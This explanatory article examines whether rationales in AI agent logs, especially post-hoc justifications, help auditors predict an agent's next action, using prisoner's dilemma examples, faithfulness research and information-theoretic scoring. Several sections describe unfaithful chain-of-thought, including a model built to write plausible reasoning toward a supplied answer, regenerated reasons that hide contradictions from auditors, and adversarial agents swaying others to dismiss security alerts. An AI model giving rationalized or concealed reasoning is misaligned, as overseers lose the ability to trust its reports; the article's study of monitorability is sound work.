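# Do post-hoc justifications in agent logs help auditors predict future choices?

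## What an agent log contains and what makes a justification post-hoc

An AI agent built on a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what has happened so far, including the result of its last action, and picks the next action, such as running a command, sending a message or making a move in a game. Developers usually keep a step-by-step record, called the agent log, of what the agent observed, wrote and did. Many actions in the log are accompanied by a sentence or paragraph that gives a reason. This text is called a rationale, regardless of when the agent wrote it. A post-hoc justification is a rationale that the agent wrote after choosing the action.

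*TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for agents, recommends logging a justification with each action so that, after a harmful outcome, an organization can work out who was responsible and correct the fault. An auditor who also knows what an agent will probably do next can decide whether to let it run unattended, which steps need a human's approval, and whether good conduct in a test will carry over to real use. Auditors may also want advance warning of how agents will behave under pressure. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, used records of ordinary operation to forecast how far a group of agents would shift under a later attack.

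The auditor can already forecast from the agent's past actions. It is less obvious what the rationales add, because a rationale can seem to describe how the agent made a choice and still be only a plausible story about it.

### The agent loop and a short log

Each step starts with an observation, such as the user's request, the output of a command, or an opponent's last move. The model may then write a chain of thought, which is text that works toward an answer before giving it. Next it writes the action in a format that the surrounding software can execute, and sometimes it adds an explanation. The software carries out the action and returns the result as the next observation, along with whatever earlier text the developer has chosen to include. This choice matters because a language model ordinarily has no memory of a task beyond the text in its input.

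Real agent logs get long. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) estimates that one task from SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, may take dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, and that an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other software.

The prisoner's dilemma provides a small example. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each scores 3 points; if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. When the game is repeated, defecting now can make the other player less likely to cooperate later. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025)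 ran tournaments of this repeated game between language models and classic strategies. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round (10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament), and no match went past 30 rounds.

The following log is invented. It uses the same payoffs and a 10% chance of ending.

| Round | Observation | Text before the move | Move | Text after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
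| 1 | No history | "Nothing to go on yet. I'll open by cooperating." | C | |
| 2 | Both cooperated (3 points each) | | C | "The other player cooperated last round." |
| 3 | Agent cooperated, other player defected (0 and 5) | "I answer one defection with one defection." | D | |
| 4 | Agent defected, other player cooperated (5 and 0) | | C | "Back to cooperation. If they defect again, I will defect until the match ends." |
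| 5 | Agent cooperated, other player defected (0 and 5) | | ? | |

An auditor who looks only at the moves will notice that the agent opened with cooperation and has copied the other player's previous move ever since. This strategy, called tit-for-tat, implies that the agent will defect in round 5. The agent's text from round 4 implies the same. But if the other player cooperates in round 5, the two forecasts differ for round 6. Tit-for-tat would return to cooperation, while the plan announced in the text is to defect until the end, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. The rationale could therefore help the auditor predict round 6, provided that the agent does what it wrote.

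Many logs would not contain that text. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 90 studies and sorted what logging systems capture into execution context, inputs and results, runtime data such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Inputs and results are commonly logged, but fewer systems keep reasoning. According to the survey, this is because software can observe an operation directly, whereas somebody has to arrange for the agent to expose its reasoning and for the log to attach it to the right action.

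### Where a rationale comes from

Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to give their reasoning and then a single letter, C or D, so the nearly 32,000 rationales they collected came before the moves. Other developers ask for the answer first and a one-line reason after it, in the same output. Language models generate text in order, so the words of a reason given after an answer cannot have influenced it.

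A developer can also ask the agent for an explanation in a separate request, perhaps much later. The model then reads the transcript and writes an account of its past action. The model has roughly the same evidence as the auditor, unless the software has preserved some hidden reasoning for it.

Logs from commercial models are harder to audit because providers hide the raw chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent Claude models return an empty field by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and supplies summaries only to developers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought steps" that appear in time order alongside the tool calls, each with an encrypted signature and a summary that may be empty. An auditor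 therefore cannot conclude from an empty field that the model did no reasoning, and cannot check what a summary leaves out.

Software can sample the action separately and, if the model's reason supports the other option, have the model write a new reason that fits the action. Magistrali and Shani did this with agents that sort security alerts.

Log-analysis tools may also add their own text. Watson, a tool that Wang and colleagues review, infers candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. An auditor who mistakes this text for the agent's own rationale is basing predictions on the tool's guess about actions already in the log.

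To tell these origins apart, an auditor needs the log to hold rather specific things:

| Origin of the rationale | What the log has to hold |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before the action | The full prompt and the unedited output, in order |
| Reason in the same output as the action | The unedited output, showing which came first |
| Explanation on later request | The time and wording of the request, the model that answered, and what it could read |
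| Provider's summary of hidden reasoning | A label marking it as a summary, and the display setting in force |
| Reason regenerated to fit the action | The discarded reason, the sampled action, and the prompt for the replacement |

Timestamps help auditors identify post-hoc justifications. *AgentTrace* (2026) proposes a logging schema that separates an agent's deliberation from its operations and their context, and preserves the order of events. The audit trail in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) marks whether the software made an entry before the action, after it or upon an error. With this information, an auditor can spot an explanation logged ten minutes after the action. It is less useful when the reason and action reach the log together in a single output. In that case, the auditor needs the original text in its original order.

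### Two senses of "post-hoc"

People use "post-hoc" to mean either that a justification was written after the action or that the reason it gives did not cause the action. A justification that presents something as the cause of a choice when it wasn't is a rationalization. A good log shows whether the justification was written after the action, but it cannot by itself show whether the stated reason caused the action.

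A justification written after a choice can still be true. Suppose a developer instructs an agent to copy the other player's last move. The agent defects without comment and, when asked why, writes that it was copying the other player. This explanation came too late to influence the move, but the rule it describes did govern the move, since the agent would have played differently under a different instruction.

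Reasoning can also come before an answer without influencing it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers built to behave this way. In one training example, the task was to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The prompt supplied the answer, −1, meaning that no number of swaps would work, and asked for "plausible reasoning" before that answer. The response then laid out reasoning steps and arrived at −1. The researchers had reused the reasoning text from the training of an ordinary comparison model and changed only the prompt, so someone reading the reasoning alone could not have told that the answer had been supplied in advance.

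Something similar can happen without a planted answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small open models on four kinds of two-option question. They trained a linear classifier to predict each model's eventual answer from its internal activations just before it began to reason. The classifier's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was above 0.98 for every model on questions about anachronisms and social acceptability, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also improved accuracy most on deduction, which suggests that the models were computing more of the answer as they wrote.

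Cox and colleagues call reasoning post-hoc when the model's answer is fixed before the chain of thought, even though the chain of thought comes first in the output. Their result is strong evidence that on some tasks the written reasoning does not determine the answer. It is weaker evidence that the stated reasons are wrong, because a model may have relied on the same facts earlier without writing them down. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives some support for treating these as separate questions. In its experiments, models reached the same answer with and without a chain of thought mostly when their initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak.

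### Faithful is not the same as useful

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what actually produced the action. An auditor making forecasts cares instead about predictive gain, which is how much a forecast improves when rationales are added to a behavior-only baseline. The baseline forecast uses only situations and past actions.

Faithfulness and usefulness for prediction can each occur without the other. After an agent has copied its opponent for twenty rounds, the sentence "I copied my opponent" may be entirely faithful but tell the auditor nothing new. Another agent might defect because of a quirk in how the prompt lists the options, and write "I don't trust this player" whenever the quirk is present. Distrust has nothing to do with its moves, but the sentence still helps an auditor who hasn't noticed the quirk, as long as the sentence and the quirk keep occurring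 together. Scores such as normalized simulatability gain, the share of the baseline's remaining error that explanations remove, therefore measure usefulness but not faithfulness.

### How a rationale could carry information about the next action

The most useful thing a rationale could contain is a lasting rule. Language models seem to have stable habits that such a rule could describe. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Payne and Alloui-Cros found that after cooperating with a player who defected, Google's gemini-2.5-flash cooperated on the next move 3.4% of the time and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini 15.5% of the time. But an auditor with a long enough log can compute these rates from the moves alone. A stated rule is more useful when the log is short, or when the rule covers a situation that has not come up yet. In the invented log, "I answer one defection with one defection" would have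 been informative in round 1, but by round 5 the moves show most of it.

A rationale may also announce a plan. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update just before a tool call, briefly stating what the model has found and what it will do next. In an example from Anthropic, the update names the file that the next action edits. An auditor can easily forecast the action from such an update, but gets almost no lead time. This is one form of leakage, in which a rationale helps only because it names the action in question or repeats facts already in the log. A plan that reaches several steps ahead, like the one in round 4, is a better test. When a developer requests summaries from these models, progress updates and reasoning come back in blocks that look alike, so the auditor cannot tell them apart.

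Much of the text in rationales repeats the situation. In the tournaments, one of Gemini's rationales began, "The opponent has defected twice and cooperated once." The baseline already contains that count, so if the sentence improved a forecast, the reason would be leakage again or that the forecaster had misread the log the first time. The choice of facts may be a little more informative. If an agent keeps citing the chance that the match will end and never mentions its opponent's record, the auditor learns something about which changes in the situation are likely to change its choices, which is close to a rule for predicting them.

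Finally, some software lets an agent reread its own rationale. The rationale can then affect the agent's next action, whether or not it accurately explained the last one. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave their models only the history of moves as memory, so a reason from round 3 could not influence round 4. By default, OpenAI feeds available reasoning from earlier turns back to its GPT-5.6 models, which it did not do for previous models. Recent Claude models also keep reasoning from all prior turns in context, whereas many older ones dropped it. Anthropic's servers decrypt the original reasoning and return it to the model, while the developer sees a summary, so the agent rereads text that its auditor cannot read.

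An experiment by Cox and colleagues suggests that such rereading could matter. Deleting the chain of thought on the anachronism questions changed at most a fifth of each model's answers, but replacing it with a misleading one changed more than half. The models tended to follow the misleading text even though most of their answers didn't depend on having a chain of thought. The experiment used small models and replaced reasoning within the same answer, not from an earlier step, so the size of the effect in a working agent is unknown. The result is still reason enough for a log to record what went back into the model at each step. OpenAI's interface reports whether earlier reasoning was eligible for reuse and which pieces it dropped, so a developer only has to save those fields.

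## Forecasting the next action from behavior alone

An improvement in prediction from adding rationales means little unless the behavior-only baseline is strong. If the baseline is weak, a rationale looks informative even when a better forecaster would have found the same pattern in the agent's actions.

### Rules an auditor can work out by hand

Here is another invented match of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The auditor wants to forecast the agent's move in round 13.

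| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | D |
| Other player | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D | C |

The simplest forecast is the agent's most frequent move, which is C because the agent cooperated in 7 of 12 rounds. Another is the agent's last move, which was D. Neither method suits this match, because each would have been right in 6 of the 11 rounds after the first.

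Better rules, such as tit-for-tat, respond to the last round. Win-stay, lose-shift also does this. It repeats the agent's last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. The two rules agree whenever the agent has just cooperated and disagree whenever it has just defected. Here tit-for-tat would have been right in 10 of the 11 rounds and win-stay, lose-shift in 8. For round 13, tit-for-tat predicts C and win-stay, lose-shift predicts D.

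The auditor can also fit a rule to the log without assuming either of these. The last round leaves the players in one of four situations: CC, CD, DC or DD, with the agent's move written first. Suppose a situation has come up n times, and the agent cooperated c times in the round that followed. The estimated chance that the agent will cooperate the next time is

p = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

| Last round | Times it came up (n) | Agent then cooperated (c) | Estimated chance of cooperation (p) |
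|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 4 | 4 | 0.83 |
| CD | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| DC | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| DD | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Round 12 ended in DC, so the forecast for round 13 is cooperation, with a probability of 0.60. The formula includes the added 1 and 2 so that a few observations can't produce a probability of 0 or 1. Without them, the single round after DD would give a cooperation probability of 0 in that situation.

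The rates Payne and Alloui-Cros measured after a model cooperated with a defector belong in the CD row of a table like this one. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) reviews work by Nay and Vorobeychik, who also modeled cooperation from the structure of the game and both players' previous moves. An auditor can extend the table to cover the last two rounds, but it then needs 16 rows. Covering three rounds takes 64 rows, most of which would be empty after a twelve-round match.

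Predicting a language model's next action by counting its past ones takes some care. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models made ten choices in a row between two actions, with instructions on how likely each action should be and a record of their earlier choices. When both actions were supposed to be equally likely, all 48 sequences from Gemma 4, an open model from Google, contained exactly five of each. Coin flips would do that in about 12 of 48 sequences. Anyone who had seen the first nine of Gemma's choices could therefore predict the tenth, which was always the action chosen four times so far. Predicting the most frequent action would be wrong every time. Nvidia's Nemotron, by contrast, chose one action eight or nine times out of ten in 26 of its 48 sequences, and predicting the most frequent action would work well in those. Auditors may therefore benefit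 from testing several simple rules on the early part of a log before relying on one for the rest.

### Recognizing a known strategy

With many short matches, an auditor can train a classifier to recognize strategies. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers to recognize four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. They trained them on artificial matches in which players followed these strategies, with a random error in 5% of moves. The most accurate classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence in order), was right about 94% of the time. They then applied it to ten-round prisoner's dilemma matches between language models and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9.

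"Win-stay, lose-shift" was the most common label for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and for GPT-4o (34.1%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common label was "always cooperate" (31.7%), and Mistral Large's was "tit-for-tat" (29.9%). The conclusion describes Llama as frequently defecting no matter what, which contradicts the paper's results.

The 94% applies to artificial players whose strategies the researchers had chosen. There is no equivalent figure for the real matches because nobody knows a language model's true strategy, if it has one. Ten rounds are also often too few to tell the strategies apart. If both players cooperate throughout, then always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift produce identical moves. Huynh and colleagues therefore added every label that fitted the moves. This is reasonable for describing a match but doesn't help much with forecasting, because once the other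 player defects, the unconditional cooperator will cooperate again and the other two will defect.

### Learning the rule from long matches

Longer logs let an auditor look for rules that nobody has named. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple bots. Their data covered 411 people, who made 129,087 choices, and four language models, which made 90,000 each. Every bot had a pattern that an attentive player could exploit, so good players had a reason not to play at random.

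The researchers compared four ways of forecasting a player's next move:

- Equal odds for rock, paper and scissors, which is how a perfectly rational player would play against another.
- A learning model from behavioral economics, in which players favor moves that have paid off. The researchers extended it to learn separately for every combination of the last two rounds.
- A recurrent neural network, which can fit almost any pattern but is hard to interpret.
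- Short Python programs from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score.

They scored each method by the probability it gave to the moves players actually made in matches held back from the fitting. The evolved programs predicted people and all four language models better than the economic model did. The programs roughly matched the neural network for people and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B, and beat it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1.

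For each player, the researchers then chose the simplest program that forecast its moves almost as well as the best program did. All of these programs learn which moves have worked and also estimate what the opponent will do. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B only count how often the opponent has played each move. Those for the two Gemini models keep a table that counts what the opponent plays after each of its possible previous moves, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. Several also include a tendency to repeat the last choice, which makes the crude repetition rule one part of a better forecast.

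Intuitions about people may mislead an auditor who is forecasting a language model's moves. The program for human players predicted the language models' moves less accurately than the programs for those models did, even after the researchers refitted its parameters to the models' moves. However, the programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other models in that group almost as well as their own.

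Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues note that their method needs no reasoning traces, which don't always reflect behavior accurately. They also say that a program can forecast well without matching the process that produced the moves. The larger obstacle for an auditor is the amount of data, because few agents leave 90,000 comparable decisions in their logs.

### Writing the agent as a program

A language model can propose plausible rules from a much shorter log. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Jha, Huang and colleagues present a method called ROTE. It asks a language model to write about 30 Python programs that might have produced the observed actions. It then gives each program a weight, runs the programs on the current situation, and combines their forecasts. If a program would have forecast h past actions correctly and missed m, its weight is proportional to

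prior × (1 − ε)^h × (ε / (A − 1))^m

Here A is the number of possible actions and ε is a small allowance for error. The prior reflects how likely the language model was to write that program.

Suppose the only candidates in the invented match are tit-for-tat, with 10 hits and 1 miss, and win-stay, lose-shift, with 8 hits and 3 misses. With equal priors and ε = 0.1, tit-for-tat gets 81 times the weight of the other rule, and the chance of cooperation in round 13 is 0.89. The fitted table gave 0.60 on the same evidence. The higher forecast depends on the assumption that the agent follows one of these two simple rules, and it is overconfident if the agent follows neither.

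Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on scripted agents and people in a small grid world, and on agents run by language models in Partnr, a simulator of household chores. Partnr is the closer match to an agent log. There, the task was to forecast which of 19 tools the agent would use near the end of a chore. ROTE's best accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 33.3% for a language model that simply read the history and named the next action, and 5.0% for a method that reasoned about the agent's beliefs and goals. ROTE also beat a model the researchers trained to imitate the agents. However, the forecasts covered only the type of tool, not the object the agent would use it on, which an auditor would often want to know.

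### Asking a language model to read the history

The easiest method is to paste the history into a prompt and ask a model what comes next. *BehaviorBench* (2026) uses such prompts for economic games. The prompts list each round's choices and end with a question, addressed to the model as if it were the player, about what it would choose in the next round.

How accurately an agent's next action can be predicted from its behavior depends on the agent. In *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave four language models the recent states, actions and rewards of agents trained by trial and error. For an agent driving a car out of a valley, the models correctly predicted which of three possible actions came next over 75% of the time. They were less accurate for a two-link swinging arm and a robot gripper. A longer history improved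 accuracy at first, but adding more eventually stopped helping and sometimes reduced it. The models' own assumptions about the best way to do a task also interfered with their predictions, which is a problem if the agent does the task differently.

A model may also read the history too simply. *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025) showed language models 200-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and asked them to name both players' strategies from a list. OpenAI's o3 named both correctly in 57.5% of rounds when one player always chose paper and the other favored rock, and in 41.5% when both players mixed their moves in fixed proportions. When one player reacted to the other's previous move, o3 fell to 0.5%, and neither of the other two models got above 1%. o3's explanations show it counting how often each player had made each move and looking for the closest match on the list. That works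 for fixed proportions but misses a rule that depends on the last round. A table like the one for the invented match would have been better for detecting such a rule.

The models in both experiments are old, and current ones may do much better. The results still suggest that an auditor should compare a language model's forecasts with those from a few simple rules before treating them as the behavior-only baseline.

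### Forecasting a group under attack

Magistrali and Shani used behavior to forecast what agents would do under conditions that their logs did not contain. Twelve copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, acted as security analysts. Each saw the same borderline alert about a data transfer and had to escalate it for human review or dismiss it. The software repeatedly paired agents at random. In the prompt, agents were told they would gain 100 points for matching their partner's choice and lose 50 for differing. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert and gave a fixed, expert-sounding argument for dismissal. In the main experiment, the honest agents could not see one another's reasons.

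The forecast had four steps:

1. **Measure the response curve.** The researchers took decisions from twelve runs, all from before any adversary arrived. They grouped the decisions by d, the number of dismissals among the five partner choices that the agent remembered. The average chance of dismissal in each group is g(d).
2. **Estimate what agents will see under attack.** Suppose k of the N agents are adversaries and the honest agents dismiss at an average rate m. A remembered partner choice is then a dismissal with probability φ = ((N − k)m + k) / N.
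3. **Predict how they will respond.** Treating the five memories as independent gives the chance P(d) of remembering each number of dismissals. The honest agents should then dismiss at the rate P(0)g(0) + P(1)g(1) + … + P(5)g(5).
4. **Find the rate that reproduces itself.** The rate in step 3 depends on the m assumed in step 2. The forecast is the value of m at which the two are equal.

With two adversaries among twelve agents, the forecast rate was 0.599 and the observed rate was 0.606. At the forecast rate, about 67% of the partner choices an agent remembers would be dismissals, and the response curve gives 0.599 again for that percentage.

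| Adversaries | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The researchers recorded each forecast before the attack it predicted, but they chose this kind of model after seeing attacks with one, three and six adversaries. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.05, a lenient threshold that a constant guess of 0.65 would have met all three times. The average error is more informative. It was 0.006 for the response curve, 0.029 for the constant guess, and 0.110 for a forecast that assumed no change from the adversary-free rate. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing how agents responded to their partners.

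This forecasts a population average, and an auditor can't use it to predict one agent's next move equally well. If an agent dismisses 60% of alerts, always forecasting "dismiss" will be wrong 40% of the time, however precisely the auditor knows the 60%. The test also covers only one model. The researchers tried Qwen and Phi models too, but these gave nearly the same answer every time to any given alert, at least when deciding alone, so there was no varied response to measure. For models like these, the most frequent action may be the only baseline an auditor needs.

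### What the agents' reasons did in the same experiments

The software in these experiments sampled each action separately, so it discarded any reason that supported the other option. It tried to replace a discarded reason only where partners could see reasons. Magistrali and Shani counted how often this happened.

| | Reasons visible to partners | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by honest agents | 92,874 | 51,482 |
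| Reason contradicted the action | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a replacement | 11.0% | 0% |
| No reason remained | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Where reasons were visible, only about 73% of decisions kept their original reason. An agent reading its partner's messages would never have seen a contradiction between reasons and actions, because the software had removed them all. An auditor reading the same messages could easily take this agreement as a sign that the reasons were reliable.

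Seeing one another's reasons also changed how agents acted. In one comparison, the researchers ran the same populations with and without six adversaries, and showed agents their partners' real reasons, no reasons, or random words of the same length.

| What honest agents saw | Dismissal rate without adversaries | Dismissal rate with adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% |
| No reasons | 55.9% | 69.9% |
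| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% |

Real reasons made the agents less responsive to the attack, but they also made dismissal more common when there was no attack. The response curve is based only on dismissals, so it can't represent either effect. When the researchers used it to forecast populations with visible reasons, it predicted more dismissals than they observed.

A behavior-only baseline is harder to define when agents talk to one another. The reason an agent gives is a comment on its own action, but it also becomes part of the situation its partner responds to. If an auditor strips all the reasons from the log, the baseline loses information that influenced the agents. Restoring them may then improve the forecast even if no agent has explained its own choice accurately. A fairer baseline would keep the messages an agent received and remove only the reasons it wrote.

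### Where behavior-only forecasts fail

The most common problem is too few observations of the situation that matters. Magistrali and Shani had this problem with a nearly identical alert that lacked one unimportant log line. Before the attack, agents had made only 11 decisions while remembering five dismissals out of five. Six adversaries make that memory much more common. The forecast was too low by 0.07 for a five-round attack and by 0.11 for a thirty-round one. Part of the error arose because agents under attack dismissed alerts more often than before, even when they remembered the same number of dismissals.

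Changes that look irrelevant can matter too. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or by 10, which does not change the best strategy. As the stakes shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish, while Mistral Large tended to become less selfish. A table fitted at one level of stakes would have mispredicted both models at another. Programs may transfer somewhat better. Jha and colleagues watched scripted agents for 20 steps, moved them to a new grid, and forecast their next ten actions with the programs ROTE had already generated. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of the other methods.

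An agent's next action is harder to predict after its goal changes, because its old actions may be evidence about a goal it no longer has. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o play a game where three players could pay into a shared pool. It never contributed when told to be selfish. When told to be cooperative, it did contribute, at a rate that varied by up to 29 percentage points with the language of the prompt. A record of the selfish agent's actions would not help an auditor predict how the cooperative one behaves.

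A baseline can adjust to such a change only after getting some forecasts wrong. Suppose that a new instruction makes the agent in the invented match defect from round 13 onward, while the other player keeps cooperating. In round 13, the fitted table gives cooperation a probability of 0.60, so its forecast is wrong. The estimate drops to 0.50 in round 14, and the table first favors defection in round 15. With hundreds of earlier rounds in the table, the adjustment would take much longer, unless the auditor gave recent rounds more weight. If the agent had written in round 13 that it would now defect every time, and meant it, a reader of its rationales could have forecast correctly from round 14.

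## Measuring what a rationale adds to the forecast

A single correct forecast could be luck. To find out whether an agent's rationales generally help, an auditor has to make many forecasts twice, once from the behavior-only log and once from the same log with the rationales restored, and compare the scores.

### Four ways to score the difference

Let A be the agent's action at step t + 1, R the rationale it wrote at step t, and L everything logged before A except rationales. The auditor wants to know whether R reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already has L.

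Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If an agent will cooperate with probability p and defect otherwise, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when both actions are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. Write H(A | L) for the average uncertainty that remains when the forecaster has the log, and H(A | L, R) for what remains when the forecaster also has the rationale. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

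I(A; R | L) = H(A | L) − H(A | L, R)

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, asked the same question about any two series of measurements, such as a sleeping person's heart rate and breathing. The resulting measure, transfer entropy, is the information one series provides about the other's next value beyond what the other's own past provides. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that this is a conditional mutual information. In one of Schreiber's simulations, neighboring units alternated in lockstep, so one unit's state completely revealed the other's. Their mutual information was 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero because each unit's own past already determined its next state.

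An auditor doesn't know the true probabilities but can estimate the same quantity from forecasts. If a reader gave probability q to the action the agent then took, the forecast's log loss is −log₂ q. The average drop in log loss when the reader also gets the rationales is an estimate of I(A; R | L).

The reader has to see the log both with and without the rationale. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make this point about neural networks' internal representations in *Conditional probing*. Comparing a representation alone with a baseline penalizes it for lacking information the baseline already supplies, so they compare the baseline plus the representation against the baseline alone. Similarly, the rationale "I'll stop cooperating after their next defection" may be very useful to a reader who can see the moves, but is of little use without them.

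Accuracy is easier to explain than bits. The accuracy gain is the share of forecasts that are right with the rationales minus the share that are right without them. A gain of five points means more when the baseline is already at 90% than when it is at 50%, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the room for improvement. This is the normalized simulatability gain:

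NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An NSG of 1 means the rationales fixed every error, and 0 means they made no difference on balance. A negative value means they misled the reader more often than they helped.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The auditor looks only at rounds that follow mutual cooperation, in which the agent cooperates 80% of the time. Its rationale is always one of two sentences.

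| Rationale | Share of rounds | Agent then cooperates | Best forecast | Forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They keep cooperating" | 75% | 95% | C | 95% |
| "The end is near" | 25% | 35% | D | 65% |

Without the rationales, the auditor does best by forecasting cooperation every time, with an accuracy of 0.80. With them, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.875. The gain is 0.075, and NSG is 0.075 / 0.20 = 0.375.

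The auditor's uncertainty starts at 0.722 bits, the entropy for a probability of 0.80. It falls to 0.286 bits after "They keep cooperating" but rises to 0.934 bits after "The end is near," and averages 0.448 bits across rounds. The rationales therefore reduce uncertainty by an average of 0.274 bits per round, even though "The end is near" increases it.

Log loss gives the same total, and also shows which rounds it comes from.

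| Rationale | Next move | Share of rounds | Probability without rationale | Probability with rationale | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They keep cooperating" | C | 71.25% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| "They keep cooperating" | D | 3.75% | 0.20 | 0.05 | −2.00 |
| "The end is near" | C | 8.75% | 0.80 | 0.35 | −1.19 |
| "The end is near" | D | 16.25% | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.70 |

Most of the improvement in the forecast comes from defections that the agent hinted at beforehand. The largest forecast errors occur in the rare rounds when it wrote "They keep cooperating" and then defected.

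Rationales can provide information about the agent's next choice without improving forecast accuracy. Suppose the agent cooperated 88% of the time after the first sentence and 56% after the second, still averaging 80% overall. The best forecast would be cooperation in every round, so the accuracy gain and NSG would both be zero. The rationales would still provide about 0.08 bits of information, and an auditor who stood to lose a lot from a defection would want to know that its probability was 12% after the first sentence and 44% after the second.

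*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading a model's chain of thought can't raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by more than √(2I), where I is the conditional mutual information in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). In the worked example this limit is 0.62, far above the actual gain of 0.075, so it's of little use for estimating a gain. It does show that a rationale that adds no information can't improve an ideal reader's accuracy. Even a rationale that adds information may not improve accuracy, as the 88% and 56% case illustrates.

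If the original percentages hold and the agent writes "The end is near" in exactly the last quarter of the rounds, a baseline that includes the round number can forecast cooperation until then and defection afterward. It reaches 0.875 without the rationales, and adding them improves none of the four measures. The sentence still predicts defection as well as before, but L now includes the round number, which predicts it equally well. The rationales might still help an auditor who hadn't thought of the round number by suggesting it, but after adding it to the baseline the auditor could stop reading them.

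NSG becomes unstable when the baseline is very accurate, as Mayne and colleagues warn. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.5% gives an NSG of 0.25, but it means only five more correct forecasts in 1,000. NSG can also fall because an agent has become easier to predict. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave more consistently with the rules it stated. The accuracy of a predictor that never saw the rules then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less room for the rules to improve the forecasts. An auditor comparing two agents should therefore look at accuracy with and without the rationale, as well as NSG.

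### Why the gain depends on the reader

Conditional mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing about the plans from them.

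Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. The uncertainty H_V(A | L) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve from L. Hewitt and colleagues extended this to information beyond a baseline:

I_V(R → A | L) = H_V(A | L) − H_V(A | L, R)

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is the ordinary conditional mutual information. If V is smaller, a rationale can add usable information by including a result the reader would otherwise have to work out, such as a count of moves that the reader would have gotten wrong.

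In one common case, the agent never rereads its rationales and the log holds everything the model receives before it acts. The next action then depends only on that input and on fresh random sampling, so a reader who knew exactly how the model responds to every input would gain nothing from earlier rationales. If rationales do improve an auditor's forecasts for an agent that never rereads them, either the log is missing something the agent had or the reader hasn't fully worked out how the agent behaves. Real readers never have, so rationales can help them even when the log is complete. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that rereads its rationales, because they are then part of its input.

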